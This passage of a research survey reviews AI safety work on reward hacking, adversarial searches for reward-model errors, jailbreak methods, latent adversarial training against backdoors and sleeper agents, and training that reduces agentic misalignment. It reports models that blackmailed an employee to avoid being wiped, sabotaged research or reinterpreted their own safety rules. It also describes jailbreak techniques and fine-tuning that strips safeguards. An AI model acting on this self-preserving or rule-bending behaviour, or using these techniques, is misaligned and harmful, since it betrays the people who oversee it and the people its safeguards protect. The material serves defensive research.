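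Rubric rewards can also make the gold score rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues found. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored its answers to new medical questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

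The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each checklist at every training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. Leaving out about half raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so stopping near the peak would have worked better than either version. But finding the peak requires the gold judge, which costs 20 times as much to run.

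Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that is easier to obtain. They have the policy write answers with the checklist in view, then measure how much the probability of those answers drops when the checklist is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around when true progress stopped, while the training reward kept rising.

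Other work changes the lists of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in them before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes a mixed approach that uses checkable answers where they exist and rubrics for open-ended questions. This approach did better than either method alone.

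### Deliberate searches for reward errors

Ordinary training finds a reward model's errors by accident. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to look for them. It writes an answer y to a prompt x, and two reward models score it: the target R₁ and a second model R₂. The policy's own reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above the average for ordinary answers

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

The constant C is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than meeting it. The search therefore favors answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates as very bad. λ was 8 or more because, with equal weights, the success rate in one test fell from 93% to 16%. The objective is loose because it accepts all such answers, whatever their flaws.

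Bukharin and colleagues scored each attack by pairing it with an ordinary answer that the target had rated lower. The attack counted as successful if a judge preferred the ordinary answer.

| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

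A policy that had simply trained too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18–24% of the time when people judged its answers, because many of them were still good. The reward models made crude errors. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation.

These attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models. The objective makes this likely because it penalizes answers that R₂ also rates highly, and so discards errors the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors common to all the models. Those shared errors could be the most important ones, since comparing reward models can't reveal them.

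To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacks to its training data as rejected answers and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. In a more independent test of whether the new reward model could still be exploited, ordinary policies could train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, though their best quality improved only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The whole process took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

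Developers can also start from a list of known weaknesses. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects for seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. None of these obviously covers gibberish or a repeated prompt. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model propose explanations for a reward model's choices, then tests them on altered answers. It identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers. Training on examples of such biases made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for bad answers with high scores and also for good answers with low scores, which a search for overrated answers can't find.

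### Jailbreaks as reward errors

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, apply the same idea to models that have no visible reward model. Any fine-tuned model π behaves as if training had maximized some reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model π_ref. Up to a scaling factor and a term that depends only on the prompt, that implied reward is

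r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

An answer has a high implied reward if fine-tuning made it more likely. For a harmless answer y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻, the reward gap is

gap = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

If the gap is negative, the implied reward ranks the harmful answer above the harmless one, which Xie and colleagues call reward misspecification. Their search looks for prompts that minimize the gap, whereas the fixed-opening objective only makes one target likely. The new objective changes what the search measures about the harmful answer, but it still uses a specific one for each request, so it isn't clearly looser.

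The gap predicted success better than the usual loss did. On Vicuna-13B, the gap correctly ranked a random pair of one successful and one failed prompt 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the usual loss. With ten tries per request, the new search succeeded on 94% of held-out requests, compared with 81% for GCG and 68% for AdvPrompter, a system with a similar training method but the usual kind of target. On the better-defended Llama-2, the rates were 11% for the new search, 2% for GCG and 8% for AdvPrompter. These figures count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. That test is misspecified, but the new search also beat AdvPrompter under two model-based judges.

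Calling jailbreaks reward errors is partly a matter of definition, because the implied reward comes from the model's own behaviour. Jailbreaks can also succeed without a negative gap. On Llama-2, the gap stayed positive for every test prompt, including those that worked. The comparison with the base model seems essential, since the search never succeeded on Llama-2 without it. It may help by discounting wording that is likely under any model, much as removing the response pattern constraint helped in *Guiding not Forcing*.

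The attacks also transferred better than AdvPrompter's. Prompts developed on Vicuna-7B worked on GPT-4 22% of the time in one try, compared with 3% for AdvPrompter. They worked on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo within ten tries. On new requests from HarmBench, the new search succeeded within ten tries 93% of the time on Vicuna-13B and 37% on Llama-2, compared with 70% and 32% for AdvPrompter. Because the two systems train their attackers in similar ways, much of the difference probably comes from the objective. The improvement therefore resembles the one from AdvPrefix, where a better-chosen target helped more than a larger acceptance set.

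## Adversarial training inside the network: a named failure or any failure

Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by searching for answers it overrated and retraining it on them. Adversarial training applies the same method to any model, usually with a new search at every training step. An inner search looks for a small change that makes the model fail, and an outer step adjusts the model to behave well despite that change. The model learns to resist the failures the search finds, so a poor search objective leads to poor training.

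### The inner search and the outer correction

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write adversarial training as a min-max problem. Suppose a model with parameters θ receives an input x and should give the output y, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. Training solves

minimize over θ: sum over examples of [maximum over δ of L(model(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

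The attacker chooses a change δ, up to size ε, that makes the loss as high as possible. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss. For an image, δ is a change to the pixels. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so researchers often alter the embeddings instead, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

Latent adversarial training makes the change deeper inside the network. Let f be the layers that turn an input into activations, and g the layers that turn those activations into an output. The problem becomes

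minimize over θ: sum over examples of [maximum over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inputs that trigger a rare failure may be almost impossible to find. Later layers represent inputs more abstractly, so Casper and colleagues expect that a small change to the activations there can trigger the same failure without such an input. As in generalized adversarial testing, some failures found this way may be impossible to trigger with any input. The training is meant to protect the model against unforeseen inputs, not against people who can edit its activations.

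The attack in this formula is untargeted, since it only pushes the model away from the right output. A targeted attack pushes it towards a stated bad output ỹ:

untargeted attack: maximize L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

targeted attack: minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The correction is the same in both cases: the model learns to give y with the change in place.

### Defending against unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted form on image classification, text classification and text generation. For each task, they implanted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They then trained the model on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations.

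The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight trojans, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some pictures. The team tested it on ordinary pictures, pictures with the triggers and 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so they ran each method at several strengths and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent training increased this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for the 18 attacks, 68% more for the patch trojans and 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare two improvements, so they don't show how large either was.

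On text classification, the advantage was only 1.1% for adversarial examples written by people and 1.0% for trojans. The task was to classify whether a passage describes somebody being injured. With two labels, pushing the model away from the right one is the same as pushing it towards the wrong one, so targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent on this task.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on two datasets with the same trojans. Latent training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset but worse on the other. They also found latent training less predictable and sensitive to the choice of layer. They chose the layer by comparing layers on both accuracy and robustness, which probably makes the method look better than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

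### When training makes other attacks easier

Training against one family of attacks can weaken a model against others. In most runs of ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, which used pixel changes of limited size, the classifier was more vulnerable to 18 other attacks at most checkpoints than it had been before training. Some runs improved its resistance to them, which fits earlier work by the creators of those attacks.

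Similarly, in some configurations for text generation, all three methods, including random changes, embedded a trojan more firmly when the training data did not contain its trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor (another name for a trojan) in a "sleeper agent", a model built to misbehave when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

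The harm isn't inevitable. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which training against attacks under two well-chosen limits on pixel changes also protected against attacks under a wider family of limits. But the limits in that family are mathematically related, and a developer can't count on jailbreaks being related in a similar way.

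### Naming the failure

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced the targeted form for three problems: jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge. For jailbreaks, each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. With the changed activations in place, the two losses are

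attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

correction loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

The attack makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, and the correction does the reverse. Further training on harmless requests preserves the model's usefulness.

The main comparison was with R2D2, which trains the model against adversarial strings produced by GCG. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while targeted latent training needed nine times as many. The saving in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold. On Llama-2, latent training did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. By HarmBench's judge, GCG succeeded 1.8% of the time after latent training and 2.8% after R2D2. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 5% of the time after latent training and 18% after R2D2.

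The target of a latent attack need not closely match the real failure, as the backdoor experiments show. These used five models that produce harmful answers when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues used a separate set of harmful text, without the triggers or the models' own harmful answers. Preference training (DPO) alone did little, and made one backdoor stronger. On one model, a safety score for answers to prompts with the trigger rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after DPO, and to 2.7 after DPO with latent attacks.

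The unlearning experiments were meant to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books and of potentially dangerous biology and computer security. One method cut a model's score on biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks cut it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the knowledge came back easily. Retraining up to 20 times on the same two examples raised the score to 63.0% when unlearning had not used latent attacks, and to 55.4% when it had.

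### The direct comparison

In an appendix, Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted latent training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untargeted attack kept only the part of the loss that makes a refusal unlikely. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for each trained model, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | Untargeted latent training | Targeted latent training |
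|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

Targeted and untargeted training did about equally well against direct requests, AutoPrompt and prompts full of examples. Against prefilled answers and GCG, untargeted training did much worse than targeted training, and even worse than refusal training without latent attacks. Against PAIR, untargeted training left the model no more robust than the original. Refusal training alone made PAIR more successful, which seems to be another case where a defence against some attacks weakened the model against others.

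Untargeted training preserved general knowledge better. Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare the two methods at the same MMLU score, so part of targeted training's lead might come from changing the model more. They also warn that in some cases most of the attacks counted as successful may be false positives. But the gap on prefilled answers is over 30 points and the same judge scored both models, so false positives are unlikely to explain all of it.

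### What a harmful example adds

Looser objectives don't always find more general failures: untargeted training has the looser objective, but it did worse than targeted training. It accepts any internal state that makes the refusal unlikely. Many of those states lead to gibberish, an irrelevant reply or a differently worded refusal, and the search can end on one of them, as it did when Llama-2 refused in Shakespearean English. The model then learns to recover from confusion, which helps little against an attacker who wants a coherent answer.

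Image classifiers don't have this problem, because every wrong label is a real error. The untargeted objective is therefore correctly specified for image classification but not for text, which may be why it looked more promising on images.

The harmful example directs the search to the relevant way of losing a refusal, out of many, and makes the correction more effective. Let p = σ(z) be the probability of a harmful token, where z is its log-odds. The slope of the correction term −log(1 − p) with respect to z is p. If a targeted attack raises p to 0.9, the slope is 0.9. If an untargeted attack scrambles the model and leaves p at 0.001, the slope is 900 times smaller, and the model learns almost nothing about avoiding that token. This could explain the weakness against prefilled answers, where the model has to stop partway through a harmful text, though Sheshadri and colleagues did not test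 the explanation.

A harmful answer is as specific as GCG's fixed opening phrase, and usually longer, but it is a real example of what the developer wants to prevent, whereas the phrase is not. Although the inner objective was tight, the training also protected the model against attacks and harmful requests outside the training examples.

### Variety without a stated target

Later work tries to avoid the narrowness of fixed targets without returning to the plain untargeted objective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that a few harmful answers teach a model to resist only one style of compliance. Their search learns 512 directions in which to push the activations at an early layer. For each direction, it measures the average shift at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. These shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximizes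 its nuclear norm, which satisfies

‖C‖_* ≤ ‖c₁‖ + ‖c₂‖ + … + ‖c_K‖

The two sides are equal only if all the shifts are perpendicular. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are perpendicular and 1.41 if they are identical, so the score is higher when directions have different effects. It is also higher when a direction has the same effect on many requests. The objective has no term for harm or refusal, yet the directions the search found increasingly produced jailbreaks, including role-play, code and answers in other languages. The model then learned to refuse under all of them.

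The table shows each model's StrongReject score, averaged over seven attacks (lower is safer), and the share of harmless but sensitive requests it refused.

| Model | Harm score: original | Harm score: targeted | Harm score: target-free | Wrong refusals: targeted | Wrong refusals: target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 38.4% | 19.5% |
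| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 4.7% | 4.2% |

About two thirds of the improvement on Llama-3 was against one attack, which disguises requests as code. Targeted training reduced that attack's score only from 22.3 to 19.2, while target-free training reduced it to 8.3. On another attack, target-free training did slightly worse than targeted training.

So a loose objective can beat a targeted one if the search also has to find many different failures. In another experiment on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and both did better than a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. They did not try 64 similar directions, or 64 directions aimed at different harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropping the target helped or whether many varied targets would have done as well.

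In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) keep the target fixed and vary the requests. They observe that a model can resist an elaborate adversarial string and still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Training on small changes around a fixed set of prompts misses these ordinary rewordings. Their method starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to generate prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective and ran adversarial training on those.

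Prompts generated this way on Llama-3-8B transferred far better than GCG's strings to five other models, one of which had gone through latent adversarial training. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the average harm score was 8.7 with the method of Hu and colleagues and 10.2 with targeted latent training. The difference was smaller on Llama-3, where the scores were 6.3 and 6.6.

### Where these defences stand

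The protection that latent adversarial training gives still varies widely from attack to attack. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) tested targeted latent training against six jailbreak methods, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 30%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls latent training more general than training on inputs, but notes that even image classifiers remain largely unprotected after a decade of work.

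Latent training may also create a weak point of its own. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied untargeted latent training on Llama-2-7B. They subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to find a "refusal direction", then removed that direction from the model. Afterwards, the latent-trained model refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original model and 38% for one given embedding-level adversarial training. The gap between 17% and 20% could be chance, but latent training was clearly weaker than embedding-level training in this test. Two components held 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests in the latent-trained model, compared with about 54% in the original, which may make refusal easier to remove.

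People who can download a model's weights can also retrain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that adding latent attacks to circuit breakers, another defence that works on activations, made little difference overall, though it helped against some input attacks. The paper notes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. The protection from filtering dangerous biology out of the original training data lasted for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models could still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

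Activation consistency training drops the inner search. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. They train the model so that its activations on the jailbreak version, just before the answer, match the original model's activations on the plain request. With about 100 pairs per model, the success rate of fixed jailbreaks fell to 4% or less on four of five reasoning models. The success rate of attackers trained against each defended model fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero on three of the five.

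The same method was less reliable against prompt injection. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections from one benchmark succeeded 30% of the time with this method and 4% of the time after similar training on the model's outputs. When the attacker could adapt to each defence, the order reversed, with success rates of 37% for this method and 57% for output training. On a small Gemma 4 model, neither defence held against the adaptive attacker. Tests on a fixed list of attacks can therefore favour the defence that is weaker against an adaptive attacker.

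None of these experiments used a model with more than 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's much larger effort trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written as text, and it isn't known whether attacks on the activations would add anything at that scale.

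## Safety training targets: cases, rules or reasons

In latent adversarial training, the correction is nearly always a refusal, but many failures have no standard correction. If an AI agent resorts to blackmail after reading in its email that the company plans to replace it, the developer must decide what to train it to do instead, because the agent still has to do something. The developer can train the model on cases that show the right action in similar situations, give it rules, or explain the reasons behind the rules.

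Training targets, like search objectives, can be tight or loose. An example conversation is a very tight target because the model learns to reproduce one particular answer. A principle such as doing what is best for humanity is loose because a huge range of answers would satisfy it. But even an example that specifies the exact answer may not show why that answer is right, and a model that has learned the wrong reason may go wrong in new situations.

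### One general principle or five named traits

Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared specific and general principles. It built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares pairs of answers according to written principles. These comparisons replace people's choices in training a preference model, a kind of reward model.

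The specific set had four principles for each of five traits in a model: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having its own identity. The general set had nine principles, all variations on the question of which answer was better or safer for humanity.

Kundu and colleagues trained one preference model with each set of principles, using the same questions and pairs of answers so that only the principles differed. They trained another model with the general principles on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. Each model had 175 billion parameters. They then tested how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one, on nine sets of about 1,000 questions.

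The specific principles worked best on the traits they named, but the general ones came close on several. The general principles did worst on insistence on an identity, where the preference models chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Kundu and colleagues suggest this trait has little to do with the good of humanity.

The order reversed on ordinary harmfulness, such as toxic or illegal advice, where both models with the general principles did better than the one with the specific principles. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers agreed on the less harmful one. The model trained on the wider range of questions also beat a preference model trained on people's judgements of harmlessness. This comes close to the controlled comparison missing for red-team models and auditing agents, because the data stayed the same and only the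 breadth of the target changed.

On the nine sets of questions, the general principles were effective only at 175 billion parameters. The next size down, 52 billion, did much worse.

Kundu and colleagues also used the general principles to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. When the training included helpfulness data, crowdworkers rated the chatbot about as helpful and nearly as harmless as one trained with the usual Constitutional AI principles, and it expressed less interest in power or survival. Without that data, it became evasive after about 250 steps. The team didn't train a chatbot on the five-trait principles, so they compared the general and five-trait principles directly only in preference models.

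A general principle also leaves its interpretation to the model. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem because the interpretation will depend on the culture and language of the training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before the system is in use.

### Training on similar cases, with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure called agentic misalignment, which Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models and in other companies' models. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent learns from company email that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

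The team used three tests of this kind, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They kept about 10,000 conversations in which the model did not take the unethical option, and trained it on those. Every example showed the right action in a very similar situation, but the training lowered the rate of unethical choices only to 15%.

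The team then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. Claude wrote the new answers with a system prompt that told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be transparent and leave final decisions to people. The team removed this prompt before training. The new answers weighed the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave. Training on the new answers lowered the rate to about 3%. The reasoning appeared in the visible answer because the team had switched off the model's private reasoning.

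In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In these ordinary chats, people ask for advice about situations where they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, discusses the risks on both sides and recommends involving the people who run the grid.

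| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice matched the largest set of similar scenarios with about 1/28 of the data, even though it was much less like the tests than those scenarios were. The post's introduction rounds its result to zero.

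Training on advice also gave better results on a separate test, an older version of Anthropic's automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on scenarios like those in the first test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. They consider training on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

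Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

One variant resembles adversarial training. The team put an instruction to stop at nothing in the system prompt, which makes misbehaviour more likely, and trained the model to give a good answer anyway. This lowered the misbehaviour rate further.

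### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the principles directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should act and why. The team had Claude write documents about the constitution in the style of web text such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. They also generated stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a base model on the documents and stories before teaching it to chat.

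Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are for blackmail alone and for a model at an earlier stage of training, so they aren't comparable with the table above. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

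Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If so, the documents and stories work by changing what the model expects an AI to do.

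The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. But the model didn't fully adopt the character the documents described. Its answers differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Which specifications generalize best

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on documents that discuss its spec changes what it learns from examples. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The model trains on these documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and then trains on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

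In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one, the reason was that the preferred cheeses are affordable, and in the other that they are American. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability documents preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents therefore determined how each model generalized the cheese preferences it learned from the conversations.

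For a more realistic test, they wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on documents and example conversations, Qwen2.5-32B's misbehaviour rate on agentic misalignment tests fell from 68% to 5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54% to 7%. Training only on examples with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The tests involved tools and long contexts, which the examples lacked, but they covered the same subject as the spec.

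The documents' advantage can also disappear. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Since no model can score much better than that, the test can't show whether the documents still helped.

Li and colleagues then compared three specs built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added many subrules, and one added the values and reasons behind each rule. The two longer specs were the same length, and all three used the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misbehaviour.

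They also counted cases of policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse by Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules and many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules and the reasons for them | 2% | 0% |

Reasons worked better than subrules here. A bare rule allows readings that its author would reject, and an explanation excludes some of them. In the terms used for search objectives, reasons reduce misspecification without making the target looser. Subrules also reduce misspecification, but only for the situations they mention.

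### When harmful training generalizes

Training a model on one kind of harmful example can also make it harmful in other ways. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on risky financial advice and bad car maintenance advice.

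A model could fit such examples by learning to be harmful only in that area or by learning to be harmful in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the general solution can be easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model fits the examples, and stable if small disturbances don't undo it.

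Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow alternative by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful case, and the apparent differences shrank as they used more test questions. A narrow alternative may still exist, since they varied only the learning-rate schedule and used only one dataset.

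The harm also spreads unevenly. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activations on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones would draw harmful answers afterward. They also trained models on answers people posted to a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

Some of the reported effects may come from flaws in the data or the tests. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length caused most of this apparent recovery. There is also disagreement over whether mixing in harmless data prevents misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of it to the standard test, whose results depend on prompt length.

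Training on good behaviour in the blackmail scenarios didn't improve Claude everywhere, which is puzzling if general solutions are easier to learn. The harmful data may conflict with how a safety-trained model behaves in most situations, so that a change in its general character fits that data efficiently. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so a small change limited to similar scenarios may have been enough to fit the good examples. Answers that argue from ethical principles may be harder to fit with such a change. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why the breadth of the training examples alone doesn't determine how far a behaviour spreads.

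### Reasons, variety or better answers?

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, which the title emphasizes. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data to match the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%, so moving the dilemma to the user did little by itself. Rewriting may have added explanations, but it could also have improved the recommendations, the tone or the level of detail. A cleaner experiment would compare answers that recommend the same action equally well, with and without an explanation.

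The experiments with similar scenarios have the same problem, because the added instruction asked for honesty and deference to people as well as careful thought. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 conversations each.

More varied training data also helps, even when it adds no new reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took harmlessness tasks for reinforcement learning, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and varied the system prompts. Misbehaviour on the agentic tests fell slightly faster during training, even though the users' requests had not changed. Li and colleagues' comparison of specs is better evidence that reasons help, because it held the rules and the amount of data fixed.

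### Results from other developers

Kundu, Kutasov, Li and their colleagues all did this work at Anthropic or with its staff. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic also wrote the constitution, generated the data and ran the audit. Results from outside Anthropic are mixed.

In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind adapted the methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on conversations about difficult advice, then tested it on four kinds of situation that differed from the training data, including a therapy role-play with a client who has delusions and tasks in which the model could meet a target by breaking a constraint. The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests. Documents helped on most, but the team spent many weeks without a positive result, and early versions often damaged the model's other abilities.

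The same team found that individually reasonable examples can generalize in an unwanted way. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they wrote many conversations in which it did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Every example showed an unclear request, so always asking fitted the data as well as asking only when necessary. Mixing in ordinary training data helped with problems of this kind.

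OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. The training documents, taken from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), describe fictional AIs that choose a good or a bad action. OpenAI trained one model on about 340 million tokens of the good stories, another on a similar amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

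On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the good stories produced the best behaviour and the bad stories produced the worst. On more realistic chat tests, the two kinds of story mostly had similar effects. On tests with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results. The stories were not about a constitution, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues had found that documents did much less on their own than when combined with example conversations. The later reinforcement learning also differed, with Anthropic rewarding harmlessness and OpenAI rewarding correct solutions. Still, OpenAI's results suggest that training a model on text about good AIs is not enough to shape its behaviour in realistic tasks.

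### Conflicting examples and missing rules

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the method under less favourable conditions. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes AIs that follow a charter favouring crews that have had less work. Another describes AIs that choose the cheapest crew.

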